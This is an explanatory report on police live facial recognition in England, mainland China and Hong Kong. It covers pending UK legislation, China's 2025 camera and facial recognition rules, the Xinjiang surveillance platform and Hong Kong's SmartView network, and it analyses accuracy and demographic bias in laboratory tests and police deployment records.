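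Rowley argues that policing will fail if officers can't use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). He also plans to use AI to analyse CCTV footage, and has to work within a tight budget. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, told the Home Office that a police officer still makes the final decision. Thompson's stop shows that an innocent person can still go through an ordeal when a human makes the decision, although the officers' doubts probably helped to keep him from being arrested.

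The Home Office gives the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival as an example. Police used live facial recognition there to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their orders or notification requirements. Supporters can argue that officers might otherwise have missed these breaches. The other 79 people turned out to have done nothing new, so police are also using the technology to check on offenders, which is a wider use than catching fugitives.

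TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect police to use facial recognition to find her over an unpaid parking fine. The Met's policy doesn't clearly rule this out. Its category of people "wanted by the courts" has no stated minimum seriousness, so a warrant over an unpaid court fine could in principle put someone on a watchlist. A statute could settle this by naming the qualifying offences.

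Police have their own reasons to want a statute. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, who scrutinises the UK's counter-terrorism laws, agreed in his *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that current law gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence. Officers who don't know the legal limits may avoid justified uses as well as attempt unjustified ones.

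### The Police Reform Bill

The government plans to put the new rules into a Police Reform Bill. On 17 November 2026, Webster was still waiting for ministers to introduce it in Parliament, and it does not appear to have been published by early December. On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including live facial recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee can question ministers and recommend changes, but it can't block a deployment.

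When the consultation began, the Home Office expected new laws to take about two years to pass, according to Computer Weekly. That would be around the end of 2027, a year after the planned start on Oxford Street. The Scottish government, by contrast, has said it will ensure police use is lawful before any deployments begin, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

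## Do China's rules bind the state's own cameras?

China has two sets of national rules, one for public cameras and one for facial recognition. British ministers have so far only promised such rules. Both Chinese sets date from 2025 and formally apply to the police in mainland China, but the police enforce one set and share enforcement of the other. Hong Kong has its own privacy law and regulator. In November 2026, its police added facial recognition to a camera network they had been building since 2024.

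### From separate cameras to linked networks

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, began the Skynet programme in 2005 to put police cameras on city streets. Sharp Eyes, which became a national programme in 2015, extended coverage to villages and smaller towns and linked police cameras with those of other owners. Nine central government bodies set a goal of covering all key public places by 2020 and sharing the video across the network. In Pingyi county in Shandong, an early site, villagers could watch the local cameras on their televisions and press a button to report trouble.

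Local rules made officials responsible for joining the systems together. Under the Guangzhou government's public security video rules (2007), as later revised, the police supervise the cameras and the city's information technology department coordinates how owners combine and share them. The Shaanxi provincial government's image system rules (2011) went further by requiring police to run the cameras on streets and squares, coordinate the merging of other owners' existing systems, and supervise how those owners used them. Police in Shaanxi were therefore both the largest user and the supervisor long before the national rules of 2025.

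Cameras from different manufacturers also needed a common way to send video to a shared platform, and a 2011 national standard, GB/T 28181, provided one. A 2017 police standard set a common format for records of the faces, people and vehicles that analytics software extracts. A county could then pass on a record of a face without sending the video it came from.

Much of what outsiders know about the analytics comes from procurement notices. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed about 76,000 of them for ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) and found orders for facial recognition even in a Guangdong township. In 2022 The New York Times reported, citing a bidding document, that police in Fujian province estimated they held 2.5 billion facial images at any one time, about 60 per resident. Such documents are better evidence of what officials wanted to buy than of how well it worked.

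Large AI models are a more recent addition. Hikvision and Dahua, China's biggest camera makers, sell systems that let an operator search footage by typing a description. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) describes AI tools across the criminal justice system, from street surveillance to courts and prisons. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a user apparently linked to the Chinese government. The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI did not establish that anyone had built the system.

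### The Xinjiang platform

The best-documented example of what police have done with linked data is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials used with the platform and had its code analysed for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The system worked roughly like this:

1. The platform collected data from street cameras, some of them with facial recognition, and from checkpoints, number-plate readers and devices that pick up the identifiers of nearby phones. Officials also visited homes and typed in details such as a person's height and the colour of their car.
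2. It flagged people whose behaviour the authorities considered suspicious. Grounds included using WhatsApp or any of about 50 other network tools, using too much electricity, driving somebody else's car, and avoiding the front door.
3. The app sent an official to investigate. The official questioned the person, often checked their phone, and recorded whether the case needed further action.

In one week in June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to police bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training" camps and detained another 706 on criminal grounds. In 2020, Human Rights Watch examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture that gives individual reasons for detention. One woman was on the list because of phone calls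 from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister.

These records don't show how many detentions began with a camera. Most of the known flags came from phones, travel and officials' forms, and the cameras probably mainly showed where people went. The records date from 2016 to 2018, and much less is known about how the platform works now.

The Chinese government called the camps vocational training centres that countered extremism, and dismissed the leaked documents as fabrications. In December 2019 it said that all the trainees had "graduated". In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

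None of the laws discussed below was in force at the time. They probably would not have prevented the detentions, because they mostly require police to stay within their legal duties. Those duties included acting against people who wore full-face veils, because a 2017 Xinjiang regulation treated wearing one as a sign of extremism.

### The two instruments of 2025

The *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, cover cameras in public places. The *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, cover the use of facial recognition anywhere in mainland China.

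| | Camera regulations (from 1 April 2025) | Facial recognition measures (from 1 June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Government departments and site operators that run cameras in public places | Any organisation or person that decides why and how to process faces, with no general exception for police |
| Siting | Only where necessary for public security, with clear signs; never inside hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets or changing rooms | Only where necessary for public security, with clear signs and a defined capture area; never in private areas such as hotel rooms or toilets |
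| Access | Operators must control and log viewing; state bodies must stay within their legal powers and duties | Operators must control access and keep faces on the device, off the internet, unless the law or the person allows otherwise |
| Retention | At least 30 days, then deletion once the footage has served its purpose | No longer than the purpose requires, unless another law says otherwise |
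| Filing | With the county police, within 30 days of starting, or 90 days for systems already running | With the provincial cyberspace administration or above, within 30 working days of storing 100,000 people's faces |
| Research and algorithm training | No specific exemption | Fully exempt |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 20,000 yuan (about US$2,760), with heavier penalties under other laws for data offences | None of their own; other laws apply |
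| Enforcement against police | Internal supervision, then orders and discipline from a superior body or "relevant" department | Cyberspace administrations and the police themselves inspect; no separate procedure for police |

The camera regulations largely do not cover the addition of analytics. They define a system as one that collects, transmits, displays and stores video, and do not mention analysing it. An operator has to update its filing if the location, the number or type of cameras, or the storage period changes. A city could connect old cameras to a new facial recognition server without changing any of these, and its filing would still be correct.

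China's rules also encourage linking cameras, by telling local governments to make full use of existing resources and avoid duplicate construction. Only the responsible government departments and site operators may install cameras in the main public places, which prevents much private surveillance and leaves the state in charge of surveillance there.

The facial recognition measures are better because they require an operator to write an impact assessment before it starts processing faces, and a new one if the purpose or method changes. This should apply when police switch on face matching in an old network. But the operator writes the assessment itself, needs nobody's approval, and doesn't have to publish it. The cyberspace administration receives a copy as part of the filing, after the operator has stored the faces of 100,000 people and the system has been running for some time.

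Two of the stronger rules have limited effect on police cameras. The first keeps faces off the internet, which would be a serious obstacle to a linked network, but Chinese police generally carry video on dedicated networks separate from the public internet, so they may already comply. The second gives people who refuse a face scan the right to prove their identity another way. This right covers one-to-one checks, such as logging in to an app or entering a building, but it doesn't help people when a street camera compares them with a watchlist, because nobody asks them to prove their identity.

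The exemption for research and training could matter a great deal to camera suppliers, who need large numbers of real faces to improve their software. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023) that Chinese facial recognition firms produced more commercial software after winning contracts with police forces that had more surveillance data. But the exemption is only from the measures, so a supplier that trains on street footage must still comply with the Personal Information Protection Law, which is stricter on this point.

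### What the Personal Information Protection Law says about the state

China's general data protection law, the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), took effect in November 2021. Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only when public security requires them. Operators may use the images only for public security, unless each person separately consents to another use. Read literally, that bars a company from training a shopping app on police footage. The article does not restrict the police much, because nearly everything they do with a camera is for public security.

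Unlike India's Act, the Chinese law has a section on state bodies and applies its general rules to them. State bodies must act within their legal powers, follow proper procedures, and process no more data than their duties require. They do not need consent for this processing, but they normally have to notify people unless the law requires secrecy or notice would impede their duties. Police could rely on the second exception in almost any investigation.

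Companies and state bodies face very different penalties. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover. If a state body breaks the law, its superior body or a data protection department can order it to correct the problem, and the officials responsible may face discipline. The cyberspace administration, though outside the police hierarchy, therefore has formal power to order a police force to correct a violation. There is no publicly known case of it using this power over police facial recognition.

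### Do the rules restrain companies more than the state?

The official account is that the camera regulations would "better protect personal privacy while safeguarding public security", as the state news agency Xinhua put it in China Daily's *China tightens public security camera management for privacy protection* (2025). Xinhua stressed the ban on cameras in bedrooms and changing rooms, the required signs, and the rules against leaking footage. These measures address real problems, such as hidden cameras in hotel rooms, which have angered the public in China for years. A guest who finds one can now point to a specific rule that requires police to confiscate it.

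The enforcement record supports the claim that companies face tighter limits. In July 2022 the cyberspace administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for offences that included collecting too much facial data from passengers. In Hangzhou, a law lecturer, Guo Bing, sued a wildlife park that wanted to scan his face at the gate, and the courts ordered the park to delete his data. Since August 2021, an interpretation by the Supreme People's Court has made it easier to sue hotels, shops and banks over face scans. It also gives a defence to anyone who uses facial recognition in a public place, under state rules, to maintain public security.

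No comparable public penalty against a police force is known. The rules may still have changed what a force did through unpublished internal orders, but residents can't rely on corrections that are kept secret.

In daily practice the police mostly enforce the rules. The Beijing Public Security Bureau told operators to register existing camera systems with the police by 1 July 2025, and its draft penalty scale (2025) names the bureau and its branches as the enforcers. Anyone may report an officer who misuses the cameras, and the regulations provide for discipline or prosecution. Those provisions could well deter an officer from using the cameras to look up an ex-wife. They are much less useful against uses the force itself has ordered, because the superior body hearing the complaint may have ordered or approved them.

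China's rules bind the state's cameras in that police have legal duties about where to put them and what to do with the footage. But the rules don't give anyone independent of the government the power to decide whether police have met those duties. This gap is larger than in England, where a council also assesses its own system but a resident can complain to the Information Commissioner or sue.

### Hong Kong adds facial recognition

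The mainland measures do not apply in Hong Kong, whose police began a camera programme called SmartView in 2024. Raymond Siu, then police commissioner, said the network would be separate from those already run by bodies such as the Housing Department, according to the South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition technology could be used in Hong Kong to fight crime*.

The network did not stay separate for long. By the end of 2025 the police had installed about 5,000 cameras and connected about 6,000 more from other departments and organisations. These figures come from *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the “SmartView” programme* (2026), a funding paper that the Security Bureau and police submitted to the Legislative Council in February. News reports give the network either 5,000 cameras or more than 10,000, depending on whether they count the connected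 ones.

The paper proposes adding over 20,000 cameras a year to reach about 60,000 in 2028, and another 6,500 by 2031. The one-off cost is about HK$4.07 billion. Software of all kinds accounts for HK$353 million of that, less than 9%, while the fibre-optic network costs HK$1.3 billion. The police proposed to engage a supplier directly, citing security and supply-chain risks. Without a public tender, outsiders would lose one chance to see what the police were buying.

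The paper for lawmakers describes an "AI-powered video analytics toolbox" that would help with "early identification of persons involved in serious crime or wanted persons", but it does not use the words "facial recognition". Lawmakers who followed the news could have guessed that this was what it meant, because police had said the previous summer that they hoped to activate facial recognition by the end of 2025, according to RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025).

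The police finally switched on facial recognition across the network on 16 November 2026. Joe Chow, the current commissioner, called it a guarantee for law-abiding citizens, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA* (2026). The community news digest *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), which compiles local press reports, describes searches of recorded footage for suspects and live alerts, for example for a missing person with dementia. In an October trial, police found a care-home resident in their eighties within an hour and a half of the person being reported missing.

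Limited computing power keeps the software from running on every camera at once, but police can run it around the clock on cameras they choose. This practical limit will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

### Approval and the 180-day limit

Each use needs approval from an officer of at least inspector rank, and police may keep the data for up to 180 days (The Star, *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network*, 2026). An inspector is a fairly junior supervisor in the Hong Kong police, ranking below a chief inspector and a superintendent. The rule should stop a constable from casually searching for a neighbour, but the approving officer belongs to the same force.

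Zhao's *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (2026) quotes a police statement describing further internal checks. Only a small number of trained officers would have access, the system would log every operation for review, and officers would check each result before acting on it. The police would keep ordinary footage for no more than 31 days.

The police have not clearly said what data the 180-day limit covers. Some reports say it covers times and locations, while one says it also covers photographs of faces. If the police keep only the results of approved searches, the data covers a fairly small number of people. If they keep templates of everyone who passes an active camera, they could look up where a person had been five months earlier, long after deleting the video. London's police, by contrast, delete unmatched templates immediately.

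The network's purposes are also broad. The Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* page lists safeguarding national security first, ahead of preventing and detecting crime. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, after the mass protests of 2019, and the city added its own in 2024. Offences under these laws include subversion and sedition, which can cover political speech. An approval rule that requires only that a search serve one of the network's purposes would not protect a protester.

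### Shopping malls

The police plan to connect the first shopping malls by the end of 2026. The news site HK01, citing unnamed sources, named four: Olympian City, Tuen Mun Town Plaza, Kwai Chung Shopping Centre and Sierra Life. Two reportedly belong to the developer Sino Group and two to public housing bodies. A police superintendent said officers could also use facial recognition on connected outside cameras, but only to investigate crimes or find high-risk missing people.

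Until now, an officer who wanted mall footage had to visit the mall and complete paperwork. With a live link, the officer can watch from the police station. This will save time in urgent cases, but the paperwork also gave the mall a chance to ask what the footage was for. Shoppers may not know about the change, since the police let property owners decide whether to post a notice near connected cameras.

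### Hong Kong's privacy law

Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance has been in force since 1996 and binds the government as well as companies. It requires an organisation to collect only the data it needs, by fair means, and to keep it no longer than necessary. The organisation must also tell people what the data is for, and normally needs their consent to use it for a new purpose. The Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data can investigate a breach and issue an enforcement notice, and ignoring the notice is a crime. On paper, this is a stronger outside check on the police than anything in the mainland rules.

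The law does not prohibit facial recognition or require a permit for it. The privacy commissioner's *Guidance on the Use of CCTV Surveillance* (2025) says that facial recognition and individual tracking "must be supported by strong justification", because the public does not normally expect them. It also recommends a privacy impact assessment before anyone installs or uses a camera system. The police commissioned an independent consultancy to assess the installation of cameras in public places, but their public description of the assessment does not say whether it covered facial recognition.

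Section 58 of the ordinance lets an organisation use data for a new purpose without consent if it has reasonable grounds to believe that refusing would likely prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. The guidance gives the example of a building manager who hands recordings to police for an investigation. A permanent feed from a mall is harder to fit into this exemption because it sends images of thousands of shoppers to police before anyone suspects a crime. The mall might argue instead that it collected the footage for security, so sharing it with police is not a new purpose. No court appears to have ruled on either argument. Another exemption covers data that the government holds to safeguard Hong Kong's security, and could free some uses of SmartView from the consent and access rules.

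The police say their lawyers and the commissioner's office consider the mall links lawful. One officer quoted the commissioner as seeing "absolutely no problem". By 8 November the commissioner's office had apparently not published its own view, so the public knew the regulator's position only through the police.

Five days later, the office opened a compliance check on its own initiative into facial recognition gates at Laguna City, a private housing estate. The gates might affect more than 8,000 households, according to *Facial recognition gates at Hong Kong's Laguna City* (2026). The commissioner had reason to act because the managers had not said publicly whether residents could keep using door cards or how long the system would store their facial data. The commissioner has not announced a similar check on the police network, which is due to cover the whole city.

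## How often are the systems wrong?

Officials who have to approve facial recognition, such as councillors in England or police inspectors in Hong Kong, can get several correct accuracy figures for the same system, because people count its errors per face scanned, per search or per alert.

### Errors per face, per search and per alert

Reported error rates for the Metropolitan Police's early trials differ widely. University of Essex researchers attended six trials and found that only eight of the software's 42 matches were correct, as Tony Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. That is an error rate of 81%. But Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, puts the older software's false alert rate at about 0.1%, averaged over four deployments.

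The first figure is the number of errors divided by a few dozen alerts, and the second is the number of errors divided by the thousands of people who walked past. To estimate how many false alerts it will get, a city has to multiply the second figure by the number of faces it scans.

Retrospective searches have a third denominator. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the Police National Database's software reports that the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. This figure covers only searches for people who are in the database. If the person in the probe image has never been arrested, the right answer is no match, and the 99% figure does not measure how often the software gives that answer.

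The false alert rate also depends on the size of the watchlist. Essex Police say on their website that the likelihood of a false alert is "less than 0.2%", and equate this with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The 0.2% figure comes from a test with a watchlist of 180,000 images, while the one in 57,000 figure is an estimate for a list of 1,800. Essex's own lists hold about 2,300, so the one in 57,000 figure is much closer to the actual risk for people scanned there.

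### The laboratory tests

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, did most of the independent testing. In July and August 2022 it recruited about 400 people, mainly through agencies that supply film extras, plus some police cadets. They walked past police facial recognition cameras in London and Cardiff during real deployments, usually ten times each. The police were not looking for them. NPL saved the video and later replayed it through the software.

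It ran the video twice, with about 4,000 passes in each run. In one run the watchlist included the volunteers' photographs, which showed how often the software found the volunteers. In the other it contained about 180,000 custody photographs, all of other people, so any alert on a volunteer was false. This list was far longer than any that police had used at the time, because a normal one would have produced too few false alerts to measure. It had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

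Mansfield used this method to test NEC's NeoFace, which the Met and South Wales Police use. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) report *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same video to test Essex's software. For retrospective search, NPL used still photographs of the volunteers and ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software behind the Police National Database, and its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the product that the Home Office chose for a new national service.

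| Software and use | Threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC, live | 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |
| | 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
| | 0.64 | 79% | 0% |
| Corsight, live | 45 | 94% | 1.20% |
| | 55 | 89% | 0.17% |
| | 63 | 83% | 0% |
| Cognitec, retrospective | 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| | 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| | 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% |
| IDEMIA, retrospective | 2010 | 100% | 5.0% |
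| | 3500 | 100% | 0% |
| | 7727 | 95% | 0% |

The thresholds can't be compared between products. With three of the four products, the operator has to choose between missing people and flagging the wrong ones. NEC's software made no false matches at a threshold of 0.64, but it missed one volunteer in five. When Cognitec's software had a 99% success rate, it made false matches in at least 2.7% of the searches for people who weren't there.

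That last rate would be much worse in practice because the Police National Database holds about 19 million searchable images, roughly a hundred times as many as the test database. At a threshold of 0.80, most searches for someone who isn't in the police database would probably return at least one wrong candidate. Trained staff therefore have to treat the results as a list of people to check.

IDEMIA did better because its scores for right and wrong matches did not overlap. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051, so any threshold between them separated them without error. But the photographs were of good quality. A blurred CCTV still would lower the scores for correct matches, and a larger database would contain closer lookalikes and raise the scores for wrong ones, so the gap could close.

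Software that makes no errors in 4,000 trials could still have a true error rate as high as about one in 1,300. The uncertainty is greater here because the same 400 people walked past repeatedly.

Supporters of the technology cite even better figures. Policing Insight reports that the 16 leading algorithms in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology miss fewer than 1% of people at a false positive rate of 0.3%, and that human observers make far more mistakes at similar tasks. These figures strongly support using software to search a database after a crime. But at that false positive rate, scanning 20 million faces, far more than any human observer could look at, would wrongly flag 60,000 people.

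### Peterborough's one possible error

Cambridgeshire Police used live facial recognition in Peterborough for two six-hour sessions in May and June 2026. *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026) reports that they scanned 56,534 faces against watchlists of 579 and 577 people. The software raised ten alerts, and police confirmed nine as correct. *Facial recognition sting scans 34,000 faces in six hours* (Elworthy, 2026) reports that about 34,000 of the faces were scanned on the first day. An inspector said that day brought seven positive identifications and two arrests, both for failing to appear in court, according to *Facial Recognition Cameras Return to Peterborough City Centre* (Dublin, 2026).

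If the tenth alert was false, then 10% of the alerts were wrong but only one face in 56,534 produced a false alert. For a town centre on two summer days that is negligible. It looks different for a large city that runs the software on its existing cameras all day:

1. Suppose 2,000 cameras each capture 10,000 usable faces a day, which makes 20 million scans. At one error per 56,534 faces, the city gets about 350 false alerts a day.
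2. A rate based on one event is very uncertain. If the true average for that many faces were only 0.025 false alerts, Peterborough would have had a 2.5% chance of seeing one or more. If it were 5.6, there would have been a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none. Those limits give a 95% range of roughly 9 to 2,000 false alerts a day for the city.
3. Now suppose the city searches for 350,000 faces, the size that one report gives for Delhi's database. This is about 600 times the Peterborough list. If false alerts rise in proportion, the software wrongly flags about one face in 90, or some 210,000 a day. The 95% range becomes about 5,400 to 1.2 million.

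The calculation assumes the same threshold, similar cameras and crowds, and independent errors. It counts scans, so a commuter who passes 20 cameras counts 20 times. NPL uses the same rule of proportion to convert its results to smaller watchlists, and says the rule holds as long as the false positive rate is small.

The weakest assumption is that the tenth alert was false. Police recorded no "confirmed" false alerts, but a form used by neighbouring Hertfordshire Constabulary defines "confirmed" to mean that officers engaged with or spoke to the person. By that definition, the tenth could have been a false alert that the operator rejected on screen, or a true alert for a wanted person who disappeared into the crowd. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) includes alerts of the second kind. For example, of 15 alerts in the city centre on 12 December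 2025, it lists 13 as true and confirmed and two as true but unconfirmed.

Other deployments suggest that Peterborough's false-alert rate is too high to be typical. Statewatch reports that Bedfordshire Police lent the vans used in Peterborough. Between September 2025 and May 2026, Bedfordshire scanned over 788,000 faces and had 135 alerts, none of them false, according to a case study by its supplier, NEC Software Solutions (2026). At Peterborough's rate, it would have had about 14 false alerts. The Hertfordshire Police and Crime Commissioner reported that 56,232 faces were scanned in Watford on one day in February, almost the same number as in Peterborough, with one correct alert and no false ones.

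The table compares estimates from these records with the laboratory results. The laboratory rates are for NEC at 0.60, with settings that let it process more faces, and for Corsight at 55.

| Source of the error rate | False alerts a day, 578 people on the list | False alerts a day, 350,000 on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Peterborough | 350 | 210,000 |
| Peterborough and Bedfordshire combined | 24 | 14,000 |
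| NPL's test of NEC | 190 | 120,000 |
| NPL's test of Corsight | 110 | 66,000 |

The second row also depends on an assumption, not stated in the case study, that Bedfordshire's watchlists were about as long as Peterborough's. Even in the most favourable estimate, the software wrongly flags 14,000 faces a day with the large database. If an operator needs ten seconds to check each one, checking them takes about 39 hours a day, or five people on eight-hour shifts. Checking 210,000 a day would take more than 70 people. Many would presumably start to click through without looking properly.

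A larger database may also include more people who actually walk past the cameras, so the share of alerts that are false won't necessarily grow as fast as the number of false alerts.

A city would probably raise the threshold. In the Corsight test, raising it by 3.5 points roughly halved the false alerts. At that rate, cancelling out a 600-fold increase would take a little over nine halvings, or about 32 points, which would raise the threshold from 55 to 87. NPL tested the software only up to 70. The increase needed may be smaller, since no false alert in the test scored above 61, but the software already missed 17% of the volunteers at 63. Some operators do accept more misses. The official record *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* shows a threshold of 0.64 at the ferry port of Holyhead, where the system scanned 2,038 faces over three days and raised no alerts.

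### How reliable are police counts?

Police records consistently appear to show fewer false positives than the laboratory results would suggest. Biometric Update, citing a company announcement, reports that Essex Police has scanned 353,000 faces since resuming deployments in 2026, with 173 alerts and no false positives. At NPL's rate for a watchlist of Essex's size, that many scans would produce about eight false positives.

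The makeup of the laboratory test group may partly explain this. Most of the false alerts came from Black volunteers, who made up over a quarter of the group, a much larger share than in most Essex towns. Essex also says it had its supplier recalibrate the system to reject poor images.

But the force's figures are hard to reconcile. Its 2025 impact assessment reported one incorrect alert in more than 383,000 attempted matches, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The force's website reports four false alerts in 76 deployments and "more than 108,000" faces, a rate about 14 times as high. The website also lists one deployment with no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention, which shouldn't be possible if every intervention follows an alert. These may be clerical slips, but with only one or four errors in total,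 a slip can change the rate several times over.

None of these records includes the people the software missed, so nobody knows how many people on the Peterborough watchlists walked past without an alert.

### Which faces does the software get wrong?

Error rates differ widely between groups, which the averages don't show. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. By age, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

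Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false matches, which removed the racial bias in them, but the software still missed some groups more often than others. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. The higher threshold is probably better for the people in a custody database, since a false match can make someone a suspect in a crime they know nothing about.

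In a retrospective search, the person harmed by a false match is usually a lookalike in the database, not the person in the probe image. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) calculated the demographic makeup of those lookalikes if police searched for faces in the same proportions as they arrest people. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the wrong top candidates, compared with about 7% of the arrests in the calculation. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. The actual shares will differ because the test database was evenly balanced and the real one isn't. NPL also found that the mix of faces police search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

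These results describe one version of one product. Biometric Update reported that the Home Office was using outdated Cognitec software and that the company's later algorithms make fewer false matches. IDEMIA's algorithm showed no differences between groups at the thresholds where it made no errors, but differences appeared outside that range. At a threshold strict enough to miss 5% of people overall, it missed almost 10% of Black women and under 2% of Asian men.

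Errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. In the National Physical Laboratory's Corsight test, all seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from three people. The published averages imply that one of them, a Black woman, triggered five of the seven, in about half of her passes. With a watchlist a hundred times shorter, she would be much less likely to have a lookalike on it. But if she did, she could expect repeated false alerts whenever she went into town, whatever the average rate. The 95% range for Peterborough assumes independent errors, so this clustering also makes it too narrow.

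### Why Essex found a different bias

Essex Police commissioned the University of Cambridge to test its system in the street. During live deployments in Chelmsford, 188 actors walked past marked police vans. At the working threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, Biometric Update reports. NPL measured 89% for Corsight at the same threshold.

Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than people from other ethnic groups, and more likely to correctly identify men than women. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told them that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black.

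The harm in Essex differs from that in the Cognitec test because the people affected really are on the list, whereas Cognitec's false matches fall on people the police have no reason to look for. If two people have committed the same offence and the software mostly finds one of them, the police are enforcing the law unequally, even if neither person has a right to escape. Their arrest figures will also reflect the software as well as the crime.

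False alerts were rare in Cambridge's test, so there was little data on them. Six people were misidentified, four of them Black, in a sample that was about one-quarter Black. If everyone had been equally likely to be misidentified, at least four of the six would have been Black only about 4% of the time. The researchers also thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation.

In NPL's tests, Corsight's software found 94% of Black men and 86% of white men at threshold 55. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could plausibly be due to chance, but this does not show that the software worked equally well for both groups. Part of the gap arose because more Black volunteers attended on the day when the software did best.

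The pattern is clearer at lower thresholds. At 45, the software found 96% of Black volunteers and 92% of white ones, with false positive rates of 3.5% and 0.1% respectively. Corsight may tend to give higher scores to pairs of Black faces, whether or not they show the same person, which would produce more correct matches and more false ones at any single threshold. Wilding and Booth mention overtraining on Black faces as a possible cause.

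If that reading is right, no single threshold will fix both problems. According to Essex Police, the Cambridge researchers suggested a setting below 55 to reduce the difference in correct identifications. But in NPL's test at 50, Black women had a false positive rate of 2.7% against the 180,000-image list, while white people had no false positives. With a list the size of Essex's, the rate for Black women would be about one in 2,900, which meets the College of Policing's guide of fewer than one in 1,000. A list of 18,000 names would push the rate above that limit. Essex paused its deployments after the Cambridge study and then chose to stay at 55.

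### Light, angle and old cameras

Differences in camera positions, crowds, watchlist photographs and software versions could each explain part of the gap between 50.7% and 89%. Essex Police (2026) says both studies found that the surroundings affect how well the software identifies people.

NPL's test conditions were favourable. All five days were bright and sunny, so the tests did not measure performance in rain or darkness. The volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. Their watchlist photographs were taken on the same day under studio-style lighting, whereas police may have only a picture several years old.

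Results varied from day to day. NEC's software found 83% of volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 94% in Cardiff. On the same footage, Corsight's software ranged from 84% to 93%, but its worst day was one on which NEC's did well. A camera position that suits one product may therefore suit another less well.

Mansfield traced some of the variation to crowding. When more than 70 people a minute walked towards the cameras, NEC's software found 85% of the volunteers, compared with 91% at quieter times. Crowding affected the detection of short people most, probably because others hid them from view. On the busiest day the software found 91% of those taller than 170 centimetres and 77% of the shorter ones. This partly explains the lower rate for under-21s, since most of the police cadets came that day.

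A camera failure in Cardiff gives the best hint of how poor camera placement affects facial recognition. The cameras failed when the temperature reached 33°C. Staff replaced them with a single camera and skipped the usual adjustments, so faces appeared smaller and at more of an angle. The recognition rate fell significantly, then recovered when NPL set the software to accept less frontal views and faces with 40 pixels between the eyes instead of 60.

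Operators of old networks could do the same, but it may increase false positives. When NPL relaxed similar settings for the London footage, the overall rate at threshold 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%, while false positives rose from 0.25% to 0.30%. Some of the extra faces were of poorer quality and more likely to match the wrong person. Poor watchlist photographs can cause false alerts too, and Essex Police blames poor-quality images for all four of the false alerts it admits to.

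The evidence is thinnest for retrospective searches of ordinary CCTV. NPL's still photographs had about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers generally took another if the first was blurred or the eyes were shut. A high street camera above head height records a much smaller face, seen from above, often in compressed video. Mansfield warned that lower-quality images may not achieve the same performance, and suggested testing them. The Home Office's 99% figure therefore applies to good photographs, but police commonly search with stills from CCTV, doorbells and dashcams.

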